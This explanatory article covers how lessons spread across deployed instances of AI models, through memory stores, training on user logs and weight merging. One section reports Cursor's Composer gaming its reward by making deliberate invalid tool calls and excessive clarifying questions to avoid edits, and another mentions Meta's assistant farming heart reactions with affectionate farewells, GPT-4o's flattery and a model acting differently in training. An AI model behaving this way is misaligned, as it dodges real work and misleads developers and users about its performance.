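# Sharing learned experience across many deployed instances of one AI model

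## What decides whether one instance's lesson reaches the others?

Sharing learned experience across instances means passing what one running copy of an AI model has learned to other running copies of the same model. A developer trains a model once and then runs many copies of it, so one may be helping a student with algebra while another books freight for a wholesaler. Because the copies meet different problems, they could learn different things. By default, what a copy learns during a task isn't carried over to other tasks. Engineers can change this in several ways, which differ greatly in who benefits and how soon.

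The models discussed here are mostly large language models, programs that take in text and produce text, including commands to other software. A model's output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. In training, a computer repeatedly scores the model's output, works out how each weight contributed to the score, and adjusts the weights slightly. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights that a company can deploy. Each running copy is an instance, and all the deployed instances of one model make up its fleet. All instances of a given version use the same weights, but each has its own context, the text in front of it during a task: the user's request, the files it has opened, its earlier steps and any error messages. An instance that works through many steps with software tools is usually called an agent.

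A model's weights don't change when it answers a question. It computes the next fragment of text from the context, without the backward half of training that turns errors into adjustments. Telling a model in a chat that it did a good job therefore leaves its weights unchanged, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. What looks like memory from one chat to the next comes from a separate database. An instance can still adapt within a session, and a few examples in the context are often enough for it to follow a new notation or house style, but it loses that adaptation when the session closes. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* likens this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories and can follow a conversation but forms no new memories.

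Developers have reasons to keep the weights frozen. If every user's feedback changed the model, malicious users could teach it racism, and even well-meaning users would eventually overwrite its earlier training, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Giving each user separate, constantly changing weights would also make the model more expensive to serve, because a data centre saves money by running many users' requests through the same weights in one batch.

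### Where a lesson can be kept

A lesson is anything learned from a task that could change how a later task goes. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts learning methods partly by whether the result is stored in the model's weights or in the "harness", the surrounding software that supplies memory, skills and rules of interaction. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) makes a finer distinction, separating the visible context from the numerical states that a model computes while reading. Software can save and reload these states, but people can hardly read them and other models cannot readily use them. To tell who benefits from a lesson, it is enough to distinguish between private context or notes, a store that many instances read, and the weights.

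The quickest way to apply a lesson is to put it in the context, where it takes effect at the next step, but models tend to do worse as the context fills. An agent can also save short notes for later sessions with the same user, which makes the lesson last longer but doesn't spread it more widely. *Prosaic Continual Learning* estimates how long such notes could accumulate, using invented but plausible figures. If a context window holds one million tokens (a token is a fragment of text, usually a little shorter than a word) and half is reserved for the current task, an agent that does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes for each will fill the other half in 50 days. The essay proposes that the next version of the model can then inherit the notes and compress them, which works because they are ordinary text.

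A shared store holds the same kind of text where many instances can reach it. Since the model itself does not change, one model can even use what another has written. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested this by giving each of two models the store that the other had built. It also gives some idea of how much text alone can change. With its weights frozen throughout, Mistral Large went from a success rate of 6.4% on 97 tasks to about 17% in the better of two memory conditions, a large relative gain, though most attempts still failed.

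An agent's ability to find and read entries usually limits a store more than the store's size does. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, caps each store for its hosted agents at 2,000 entries of roughly 25,000 tokens each, according to its *Using agent memory*. That comes to 50 million tokens, while the larger context windows that Transformer describes hold one or two million. An agent can therefore read only a small part of a full store at once, and it gains nothing from entries it never opens. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* uses the term "functional forgetting" for an entry that still exists but ranks too low in search results for an agent to find it.

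Once training has worked a lesson into the weights, every instance can use it without searching for it, and the lesson may carry over to situations unlike the one that taught it. The same paper describes how engineers pooled trajectories (full records of individual tasks) from a fleet of 16 robots with corrections from human operators, trained a single control policy on the combined data, and loaded it back onto every robot. Success rates across eight tasks, including grocery-restocking routines of three to five minutes, rose to 95%. Sixteen robots doing eight tasks are a much easier case than a language model with millions of users, but the cycle is the same. However, updating weights is slow and imprecise. Training spreads a lesson across many weights, so nobody can locate it, give it an expiry date or delete it alone, and repeated updates can damage unrelated abilities.

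| | Private context or notes | Shared store | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | One session; with saved notes, the same user's later sessions | Every instance that has access and retrieves the entry | Every instance running the new checkpoint |
| Delay | None within the session | Seconds to minutes, or the next session | Usually weeks or months |
| Capacity | Up to one or two million tokens at a time | Tens of millions of tokens, of which an instance reads a little | Very large, but new training can overwrite old abilities |
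| Legibility to humans | Plain text | Plain text, often with a record of who wrote it | No readable entries |
| Ease of reversal | End the session or delete the note | Edit, delete or restore an earlier version | Retrain, or return to an old checkpoint and lose its successor's other gains |

Removing a lesson from a store can be harder than the table suggests. If an agent has already condensed an entry into a summary, or a developer has trained on it, deleting the entry leaves the summary or the trained weights unchanged. When it is unclear where an improvement is stored, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, suggests clearing the context, removing the stored records or restoring the earlier weights, and then checking whether the improvement remains.

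### One rejected date

Suppose a wholesaler's agent books deliveries through a carrier's software interface. On Monday morning it submits a pickup date as 03/04/2027 and gets an error. After a couple of attempts it learns a lesson that fits on one line: the interface accepts only dates in ISO 8601's year-month-day order, such as 2027-04-03.

If the line stays in the session, the agent gets the remaining bookings right until the session ends. A colleague's instance makes the same mistake on Monday afternoon, and the first user's new session makes it again on Tuesday unless the agent saved a private note. Each repetition adds a failed call and a few seconds of delay. Across a large fleet, that could add up to a lot of waste, which would be hard to notice because each session contains only its own small failure.

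If the agent writes the line into a store that all the wholesaler's agents use, the colleague's session can start with the right format that same afternoon. A rival firm with the same carrier and the same model gets nothing, because the wholesaler's access rules don't let it use the store. GitHub (2026) describes a similar case, in which the code review agent of its programming assistant, Copilot, learns a logging format. Another Copilot agent checks the stored memory and applies the format, and a command-line tool later uses it to find the right log file and timestamps. Anthropic's sample entry for a new store is also a formatting rule, which includes the words "Dates are ISO-8601".

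Getting the lesson into the weights takes longer. The developer needs permission to use the session, then has to select it from many others, train on it, and test and release the resulting checkpoint. Some months later, every instance may make a better first guess, including those at firms that have never dealt with this carrier. They probably won't have learned the specific rule, because one failed call among millions of trajectories has little effect. Training is more likely to strengthen a general habit, such as trying ISO 8601 first or reading the error message before guessing again. The model might learn the rule itself if a great many sessions ran into the same interface.

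If the carrier revises its interface in the summer to require the day first, the lesson will turn out to have held only for the earlier version. Someone at the wholesaler can correct the store entry in a minute, but a checkpoint trained on the spring's records will keep favouring the old format until a later one replaces it. Until then, a note in the context has to override that tendency. This is a good argument for the order that *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends, in which an agent first tries out lessons in external storage and only patterns that hold up repeatedly go into the weights.

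### Levels of continual learning

Continual learning usually means learning that continues after deployment and lasts beyond the session. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly and sorts systems into levels by what changes in them. A frozen system carries nothing over from one turn to the next, so its responses to a given input follow the same distribution regardless of who enters it or when. At CL1, information builds up over the turns of a session and disappears when it ends, as in any multi-turn chat. CL2 adds an external store that the system can write to and consult in later sessions. The paper's examples include memory features and agent skills, which are written procedures that an agent loads when a task calls for them and that teams can pool in libraries. At CL3, the weights change after deployment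 in response to experience, which the paper describes as still a matter of research. A system can combine levels, as an assistant with a memory feature does with CL1 and CL2.

The scale measures how persistent a lesson is, not how many instances share it. A CL2 store can belong to one person or to a company with 50,000 staff. Even at CL3, a lesson may not reach other instances. Titans, an experimental design from Google, updates the weights of a small memory module while the model reads. In a commercial service, each user or session would need its own version of that module, so a lesson could be stored in weights and still be private. Retraining the whole fleet's checkpoint on records of use resembles CL3 but is slower. Experience does change the weights, but on the developer's machines, and each released checkpoint stays fixed while in service. Developers can shorten the delay by training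 on user interactions almost as they arrive, but the other instances still have to wait for the new checkpoint.

So the reach of a lesson depends on where it is kept and on who has access to that place.

### What products share in late 2026

Most memory features are limited to one user's account. Claude saves topics as the user chats, so a deadline changed in one conversation stays changed in the next. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a memory for each user and another for each project. Owners of a company subscription can turn the feature off for everyone but cannot view or edit a member's individual memories, although memory entries do appear in data exports. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT also draws on one person's material, including past chats, files and connected apps. To remove a saved memory fully, the user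 has to delete the memory, the chat in which it first came up and any other copies.

Sharing within an organisation is a separate product decision, and the boundaries follow the structure of the workplace. Copilot stores personal preferences, which follow one user, and facts about a code repository, which are available to everyone who has Copilot's memory feature and access to that repository. It creates these facts only from the activity of users who have permission to change the code. Copilot checks each fact against the current code before relying on it, and deletes entries that go unused for 28 days. When an administrator deletes a fact, it disappears for everyone who uses memory in that repository, according to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*. Because sharing depends on the repository rather than the employer, the people who share a lesson on an open-source project may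 work for many different companies.

Claude Tag, an assistant for workplace chat channels, separates its memory by channel. According to Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*, what Claude learns in a public channel is available across the workspace. In a private channel, Claude keeps a separate store and can read the common one but not write to it. Direct messages stay separate. If a private channel later becomes public, its old memory does not move with it. Companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's platform choose the boundaries themselves. Each session starts with a fresh context, and the developer can attach up to eight stores to it. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* suggests combining an organisation-wide store that agents can only read with per-user stores that they can also change.

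None of these products lets one customer's agents write to a memory that every other customer's agents read. The companies describe training as the way lessons pass between customers, and it depends on permission. Anthropic may train on consumers' chats and coding sessions if the user allows it, after removing the link to the user's identity, according to *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*. It may also use conversations flagged for safety review and material that users submit as feedback. Anthropic does not train on commercial customers' chats or coding sessions unless they opt in or send material as feedback. Similarly, OpenAI lets users of personal accounts control training through a setting and excludes business workspaces' content by default.

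The lesson from the wholesaler's rejected date would therefore probably never reach the model's weights if the firm has an ordinary business contract. A sole trader who hit the same error on a personal account, with the training setting on, might pass the lesson on to everyone. Businesses probably generate much of the specialised experience worth pooling, but their contracts keep most of it out of training unless they opt in.

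## How does use of a model become training for its next version?

A developer with permission to learn from its users can log how they use the model, convert their behaviour into scores or corrected answers, and use these to adjust the model's weights. It then tests the new checkpoint and releases it to the same users, who produce more logs. The industry calls this loop a data flywheel, on the theory that a better model also attracts more use.

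Companies differ greatly in how long they take to turn use of a model into an improved version. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it", but the improvements come in a later version of the model. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain say that most developers train on fixed datasets or paid labellers' work and release a named model every few months. Their company, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has completed the cycle of use, training and release in hours.

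### From a keystroke to a training signal

Code completion gives the simplest logs. The editor suggests the next few words or lines, and the programmer accepts or ignores them. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open reproduction of Cursor's method from October 2025, counts a suggestion as accepted when the user presses Tab and as rejected when ten seconds pass or the user edits something else. Some recorded rejections may therefore only mean that the programmer looked away, for example to answer the phone.

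When a programmer rejects a code suggestion, the rejection doesn't show what the right suggestion would have been. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) recover that from what the programmer types next. Their system, built for Tencent's CodeBuddy assistant, records the text on either side of the cursor and tracks what appears between. When the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, the system takes whatever is now in the gap as the correct answer. A second model trims it to the part the programmer needed at that moment, and a checker filters out broken code, passwords and personal information. The team also reduced the number of trivial completions, such as closing brackets, and of examples where the correct output was no suggestion, because too many of those made the model less likely to suggest anything.

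Very little of the traffic becomes training data. CodeBuddy had over 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, each making about 273 requests a day, for a daily total of about 2.7 million. The main training set held 50,000 samples, less than 2% of one day's requests.

Conversations are harder to score, since most people never press a feedback button. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a judge model that reads the replies of one company's senior engineers to their coding assistant. When an engineer rephrases a request, for example, the assistant probably misunderstood it. For each reply, the judge records whether the engineer's verdict on the assistant's work was good or bad, how confident it is in that reading, and whether the verdict was fair. The fairness label matters because people also blame an assistant for misunderstanding vague instructions.

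*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta used the heart emoji that users can attach to a chatbot's message. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so the team trained a separate reward model to predict how likely a response is to get one. This model can score any response, including ones no user has seen. Across ten versions of Meta's assistant, the reward model's average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts.

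The training method depends on the form of the signal. If the developer has a corrected answer, as in Echo, the developer can use ordinary supervised training, which makes the model more likely to produce that answer. If the developer has only a score, training requires reinforcement learning, in which the model produces varied outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Echo raised the share of suggestions that Tencent's programmers accepted from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months. The team was refining its filters throughout, so the rise reflects both the logs and better use of them. Acceptance also rose outside Tencent, from 25.0% to 37.6%, so corrections made by one company's staff helped programmers elsewhere. But while acceptance among those outside users rose by half, the AI-written share of their code rose by only an eighth, from 36.1% to 40.6%. The suggestions have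 probably become fewer or shorter, and the model seems to have learned a good deal about what not to propose.

### Cursor Tab: a new checkpoint every two hours

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit. It runs each time the user types or moves the cursor, and in 2025 Jackson and colleagues reported that it handled over 400 million requests a day. Often there is no clue about what the programmer will do next, and a wrong guess is a distraction. In 2022, an outside researcher found that GitHub Copilot dealt with this problem by using a separate filter to suppress suggestions with a score below 15%. Cursor wanted the Tab model itself to stop making suggestions that users would reject.

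In the simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

That is positive only when *p* is above 25%. A model trained to maximise the reward will therefore make a suggestion only when it has more than a one-in-four chance of being right, even though nobody told it to estimate a probability. Cursor's real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on jumps to other places in the code.

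Rolling out a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, each step could draw on roughly 25 to 33 million requests. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would again accept about 30, while rejected suggestions would fall from 70 to 49. This helps users, who have fewer unwanted suggestions to read, but the model, like Echo, mostly improved at predicting when not to make a suggestion.

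### Why the data must be fresh and plentiful

Cursor releases so often because its training method needs on-policy data, meaning data produced by the same version of the model that it is training. The method relies on a result called the policy gradient theorem. Write π_θ(*a* | *s*) for the probability that a model with weights θ takes action *a* in situation *s*, and *R* for the reward. The direction in which to move the weights to raise the average reward *J* is then

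∇*J*(θ) = E[ *R*(*s*, *a*) · ∇ log π_θ(*a* | *s*) ].

Each update makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward they received. The update must be averaged over the actions the current model takes. After one update, the existing logs record the previous version's actions, so they no longer provide this average.

Suppose Tab keeps suggesting a logging statement that programmers don't want. One update on their rejections makes the suggestion rare. The logs from before the update still contain thousands of those rejections, and a second update on them would suppress the suggestion further, perhaps until the model omits logging statements where people do want them. The old logs also don't show whether programmers would accept what the model now suggests instead, so Cursor has to deploy the new checkpoint and record how they respond.

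The signal is also very noisy. Suppose a suggestion has a 30% chance of acceptance, and the reward is 0.75 if it is accepted and −0.25 if it isn't. The suggestion is worth showing because its average reward is 0.05, but it would take over 300 showings before the measured average was two standard errors above zero. The problem is worse in an agent's session, where one irritated reply may follow dozens of actions without indicating which one was bad. The noise averages out only over large batches.

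Simulated training lets the developer control for a problem's difficulty by having the model attempt it several times and comparing the results. RLinf could not do this in its live setup, where each request gets one response and one judgment. Its small model still improved from 4.5 to 6.9 on a ten-point scale and scored higher than a model about twenty times its size. However, another AI model played the users and also scored the test, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method works with people.

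A developer that releases every few months cannot use its logs the way Cursor does, because many of them come from versions it has already replaced. The logs still show what users want done, and engineers can rebuild those requests as simulated tasks. A programmer's corrected line is also a valid answer whichever model made the first attempt. Releasing less often leaves more time to mix in other training data and test the result, but it does not give the developer quick feedback on the newest model's mistakes.

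### Composer: the same loop for an agent

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits whole projects. Cursor trains its named versions mainly in simulated programming environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it. Cursor researcher Federico Cassano said in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one, and that it behaves differently in training than in production. Training on real sessions avoids both problems.

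In March 2026 Cursor was using its coding agent's sessions with users to train the agent's next version, a method it calls real-time reinforcement learning. Software in the editor records how users respond to the agent's work. In each cycle, Cursor gathers billions of tokens from sessions with the current checkpoint, distils them into rewards and computes an adjustment to all the weights. It then tests the new checkpoint, using CursorBench, which it builds from its own engineers' coding sessions, among other tests. If nothing has got significantly worse, Cursor deploys the checkpoint to users who let the editor choose their model. The cycle takes about five hours, so several checkpoints can go out in a day. This pace is possible because most users respond within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks and people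 judge finished work instead of single edits.

Cursor measured the effect of this training on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at the same time. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%.

Because the two groups worked side by side, the test is good evidence that the loop changed the model in directions users cared about, but weaker evidence of how much the model learned. Cursor didn't report starting rates, margins of error, or the number of five-hour cycles behind the results, so readers can't use the 2.28% figure to estimate the change over a month. The largest change was in speed, which isn't evidence of new knowledge. The share of edits that persist can also rise because the agent attempts only safe edits.

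Composer 2, the next named version, scored 61.3 on CursorBench, up from 44.2 for Composer 1.5, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) by Cursor's research team. The team started from Kimi K2.5, an open model that scored 36.0 by itself, trained it further on code, and then ran large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. Benchmark scores can be compared only loosely with edit-survival rates, but the large published gain came from a conventional release. Cursor attributed the improvements in Composer 2.5, released in May, to more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods. On this evidence, most of the improvement comes from other training, and real-time learning from users makes fine adjustments on top of it.

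The simulated runs also depend on fresh data. During Composer 2's training, the machines generating its attempts could load new weights partway through a task. The compressed changes came to a few gigabytes for a model of about a trillion weights. Once training has found the right adjustment, sending it to every copy of a model thus requires transferring fairly little data.

### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

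Reward hacking means scoring well on a training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. For instance, if the reward favours simple functions, a coding model may split its code into absurdly small ones. Live training creates more opportunities for this, because the model can learn to exploit a mistake anywhere in the logging or scoring.

Cursor found one such mistake in how it handled tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read a file or run a program. It had been discarding every example that contained an invalid call. Attempting a hard task risked a negative reward, while an invalid call led to no reward, positive or negative, so Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures. Cursor doesn't explain in its account how the staff noticed the problem.

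The other hack was less obvious because it resembled what a good assistant does when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The reward never penalised asking too many, and the rate of editing fell steeply. Cursor's engineers noticed the fall in their monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour.

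Both hacks exploit the feature that made Tab better, a score of zero for showing nothing. This works for Tab because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing. But someone who asks an agent to repair a program needs the repair, so letting the agent abstain without penalty is a mistake.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such cheating is harder to get away with in live use. A simulated test just records a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and will object, so each attempted hack becomes a bug report. The argument has some merit, since an agent that won't edit wastes real users' time. But their own examples support it only in part, because engineers watching a graph, rather than users, caught the excess of questions. Jackson and colleagues also assume that the reward "truly captures what users want", but the hacks arose because it didn't.

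Meta's experiment is a more serious problem for the argument because users liked what the model was doing. Han and colleagues trained versions of an assistant with different weights on the predicted heart reaction and tested each on at least a million prompts from live traffic. A moderate weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a heavy one by 28%. The heavier weight also reduced helpfulness more, as scored by a separate reward model, and pushing the signal too far produced repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!". People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so an affectionate goodbye is an easy way to get one, and hardly anyone would report it as a fault. OpenAI had the same problem in 2025 and withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users.

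Users will expose a cheat that harms them in a way they can see. They are much less likely to expose one that pleases them or does its harm later. In programming, an edit can stay in the code for months because nobody has found the security hole in it. Dong and colleagues raise a related worry about Echo. The code a programmer leaves behind may be a quick workaround, and the training would teach it as the right answer.

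### What the terms of service let in

A developer can learn only from sessions it is allowed to keep and use. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI distinguish between personal and business accounts in much the same way, but they differ in what they exclude and how long they keep the rest.

| | Personal accounts | Retention | Business customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chats and coding sessions, if the training setting is on; not incognito or deleted chats | Up to five years with the setting on, otherwise 30 days | No training unless the customer opts in |
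| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex content, unless the user opts out; not temporary chats | No fixed period in its training policy | No training by default; customers can opt in |
| Google | Gemini app chats, if "Keep Activity" is on; not temporary chats | 18 months by default; three years for chats seen by human reviewers; 72 hours with the setting off | No use of paid API traffic to improve products; no training on Workspace content outside the customer's domain without permission |

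Defaults matter because many people never open the settings page. Until 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if the user had switched the setting on. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reported that Anthropic could now use chats for training unless the user switched the setting off. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, users who later change their minds can keep their old chats out of future training, but not out of runs already in progress or models already trained.

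Giving feedback can override a user's decision to opt out of training. If someone who has opted out at OpenAI presses thumbs-down, the company may train on the entire conversation. Similarly, under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, feedback sent with Keep Activity off can include the last 24 hours of the user's chats. These conversations are useful because each comes with the user's judgment, but they over-represent people who were pleased or annoyed enough to press a button.

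A business can contribute its sessions by joining Anthropic's Development Partner Program, described in Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*. Google does not use paying developers' prompts and responses to improve its products, according to its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*.

Permission to keep data is separate from permission to train on it. According to Anthropic's *Data policies*, some businesses using Claude Code can arrange for Anthropic to keep no transcripts on its servers, which leaves it none to train on. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for its Mythos-class models on every platform, and under its terms this requirement overrides earlier promises to keep nothing. Anthropic's stated purpose is safety review, so the rule lets it keep more business sessions on its servers but not train on them.

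A developer can get around the shortage of business data by learning from its own employees. Echo's training data came from programmers at Tencent Cloud, the judge in *The Verification Horizon* read the sessions of in-house engineers, and Cursor drew its benchmark from its own staff. This works well for software, which AI companies write all day, but it helps much less in teaching a model how a wholesaler books freight.

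### Cars and robots

Companies used this loop with robots and cars before language models became common. In 2016 Google researchers pooled more than 800,000 grasp attempts from up to 14 robot arms to train one network, and put updated versions back on the arms while they were still collecting data. Tesla described a version for customers' cars in 2019. When engineers found something the vision system got wrong, such as a bicycle mounted on the back of a car, they collected similar images from the fleet, labelled them and retrained the network. They could also run a new network in the background in customers' cars and compare its decisions with what the drivers did.

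Physical work makes some of the scoring easier. A gripper either holds the object or drops it, and a driver who takes the wheel marks the moment when something seemed wrong. In the 16-robot fleet described earlier, operators' corrections recorded failures and supplied better actions. The operators could see what the robot was supposed to be doing, which the judge of a chat log often has to guess.

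## Can weight changes learned by separate copies be combined?

The robot fleets sent their experience to one place, where a single training run learned from all of it. A developer could instead leave the experience where it was collected, train a separate copy of the model on each part, and gather only the changes to the copies' weights. This might suit a wholesaler that won't hand over its sessions. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton says chatbots can learn far more than any one person because their copies average their weight changes. Averaging is exact if the copies combine their changes after every training step, but it becomes less reliable the longer they train apart and the more their tasks differ.

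### Averaging after every step

Training measures a model's mistakes with a number called the loss. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases, and a training step moves all the weights a little way in the opposite direction. Suppose several copies start from the same weights *w*, and copy *k* holds *n*ₖ of the *n* training examples. If *F*ₖ(*w*) is the average loss on copy *k*'s examples, the average loss on the pooled examples is

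*f*(*w*) = Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*) · *F*ₖ(*w*).

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. If every copy takes one step of size η on its own examples, the weighted average of the resulting weights is therefore

Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*) · [*w* − η∇*F*ₖ(*w*)] = *w* − η∇*f*(*w*),

which is exactly the step that one model would have taken on all the data. This holds however different the copies' data are. Developers rely on it whenever they train a large language model, because the default method splits each batch of text among many machines and combines their gradients at every step.

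McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, started from this equality to train models on people's phones without uploading their photos and messages. Phones have slow connections, so an exchange after every step would take too long. In their method, called federated averaging, each phone takes many steps before it sends its weights to a server. The server then computes

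*w*_new = Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*) · *w*ₖ

and sends the result back for the next round. If one phone has 300 examples and the other 100, the new weights are three-quarters of the busier phone's weights plus a quarter of the other's. This reduced the rounds of communication by a factor of 10 to 100.

### Why copies drift apart

The equality fails from the second step on, because each copy then computes its gradient at its own new weights. A model with a single weight, starting at 0, illustrates this. Let copy A's loss be 4.5(*w* − 1)² and copy B's be 0.5(*w* + 1)², with equal amounts of data. A's loss is lowest at 1 and B's at −1, but A's rises nine times as steeply, so the average loss is lowest at 0.8. With a step size of 0.05, the first step moves A's weight to 0.45 and B's to −0.05. The average of these weights is 0.2, the same as after one step of pooled training.

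If each copy trains until it stops improving, A ends at 1 and B at −1. Their average is 0, where they started. Another round gives the same result, while a model trained on the pooled data would settle at 0.8.

In *SCAFFOLD*, Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) call this client drift. A client is a device or site that trains one copy. They proved that client drift slows federated averaging even when every copy takes part in every round and the gradients contain no noise. Smaller steps reduce the drift but also slow learning. In their method, each copy keeps estimates of its own usual gradient and the average gradient across all copies, and corrects each step by the difference. With this correction, both copies in the example would first move to 0.2. In reinforcement learning, the copies' environments can differ as well as their data, and *Beyond Easy Clients* (2026) cites a proof that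 averaging gives worse results the more the environments differ.

Averaging also depends on a shared starting point. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. The average was far worse than either network when the two started from different random weights, but it did better on the full training set than either one when they started from the same weights. A network can store the same skill in many different arrangements of weights, so the weight in a given position may serve unrelated functions in two networks that started differently.

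### How rarely copies need to synchronise

Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method adapts federated averaging to training language models in data centres with poor connections between them. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard, Feng and colleagues gave eight copies of a small model different kinds of web text and let each train for 500 steps between exchanges. The server treats the average change as one large gradient and applies it with momentum, so part of the previous rounds' movement carries over. Plain averaging did poorly in the same setup. With momentum, the model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower means better text prediction), against 15.30 for copies that used the same amount of data and computing but synchronised at every step. A single model that worked through as much data in eight times as many steps reached 14.72, but took eight times as long.

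Each of these steps covered 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, so a copy read about 260 million tokens between exchanges, well over 100 times what the larger context windows hold. In a deployed fleet, the equivalent would be a big customer's traffic, not one instance's session.

Training copies separately does less harm in larger models. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) synchronised copies every 30 steps in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. With eight copies, the loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for a model of 35 million weights, but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. At 10 billion weights, two copies did slightly better than ordinary training and four did slightly worse, both by less than 0.3%. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), eight copies trained without waiting for one another, and the results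 still matched ordinary training in models of up to 9 billion weights.

Copies can thus train for hundreds of steps without synchronizing. But these copies were all learning the same general skill, mostly from portions of one collection of text, and they returned to common weights many times during training. An agent that spends months booking freight for one customer would have neither advantage.

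### Adding and subtracting finished models

Engineers can also combine copies only once, after each has finished training. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the usual way of describing this. Subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned weights, meaning those after further training on one task, and the result is a task vector:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_original.

It records how far, and in which direction, training moved each weight. To give one model several skills, engineers add the task vectors to the original weights, usually scaled by a factor λ:

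θ_merged = θ_original + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + …).

With two copies and λ = ½, this is the plain average.

Suppose one copy learned from a carrier that wants the year first in dates, another learned from a carrier that wants the day first, and a single weight controls the order. Training changed that weight by +0.4 in one copy and by −0.4 in the other. Merging uses only these two numbers, which cancel whether they are averaged or added, so the merged model behaves as if neither copy had learned anything. A model trained on both sets of bookings could learn to check which carrier it was dealing with, and a written store could keep both rules with the carriers' names attached.

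Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, found such sign conflicts even between two models, and more of them as the number of models grew. Their method works in three steps:

1. Trim each task vector, keeping only the largest changes (typically the top 20%) and setting the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the positive changes and the negative changes across copies, and choose the sign with the larger total.
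3. Average only the changes that have the chosen sign, and discard the others.

If the changes were +0.4 and −0.3, the plain average would be +0.05, too small to do much. TIES keeps the larger change, +0.4, in full and drops the −0.3, so one copy's lesson is kept and the other's is lost. If the changes were exactly +0.4 and −0.4, they would cancel, and the published formula would choose no sign and have nothing to average, so software needs a rule for ties. The version in *SimMerge* (2026) keeps the change from whichever model comes first in the list. Both choices are made without checking which copy's lesson is true.

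Real lessons involve many weights, so a lesson usually survives the loss of one. Yadav and colleagues found that a model performs about as well with only the largest fifth of its changes as with all of them. Resolving conflicts still helped considerably in their tests. On the language model T5-Large, plain averaging scored 59.6 and TIES 74.4, but joint training on all the tasks scored 88.1. TIES isn't always the best choice. *Essential Subspace Merging for Multi-Task Learning* (2026) merged five specialised versions of a Llama model. TIES scored 36.8 in that test, behind simple addition of scaled task vectors at 42.1 and the paper's own method at 45.4.

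### Results against joint training

Few researchers have compared merged agents with an agent trained jointly on the same data, because people usually merge when they can't pool the data. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) reports this comparison on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out errands across simulated phone apps. One copy of an 8-billion-weight model trained on the easiest tasks and another on harder ones. The merged versions completed 24 and 26 of 168 test tasks, the jointly trained model completed 27, and the original model completed 11. With so few successes, the differences among the trained models could easily be chance. On a measure that gives partial credit, the jointly trained model clearly outscored the merged versions, 0.54 to about 0.45, and so did the copy trained only on the harder tasks.

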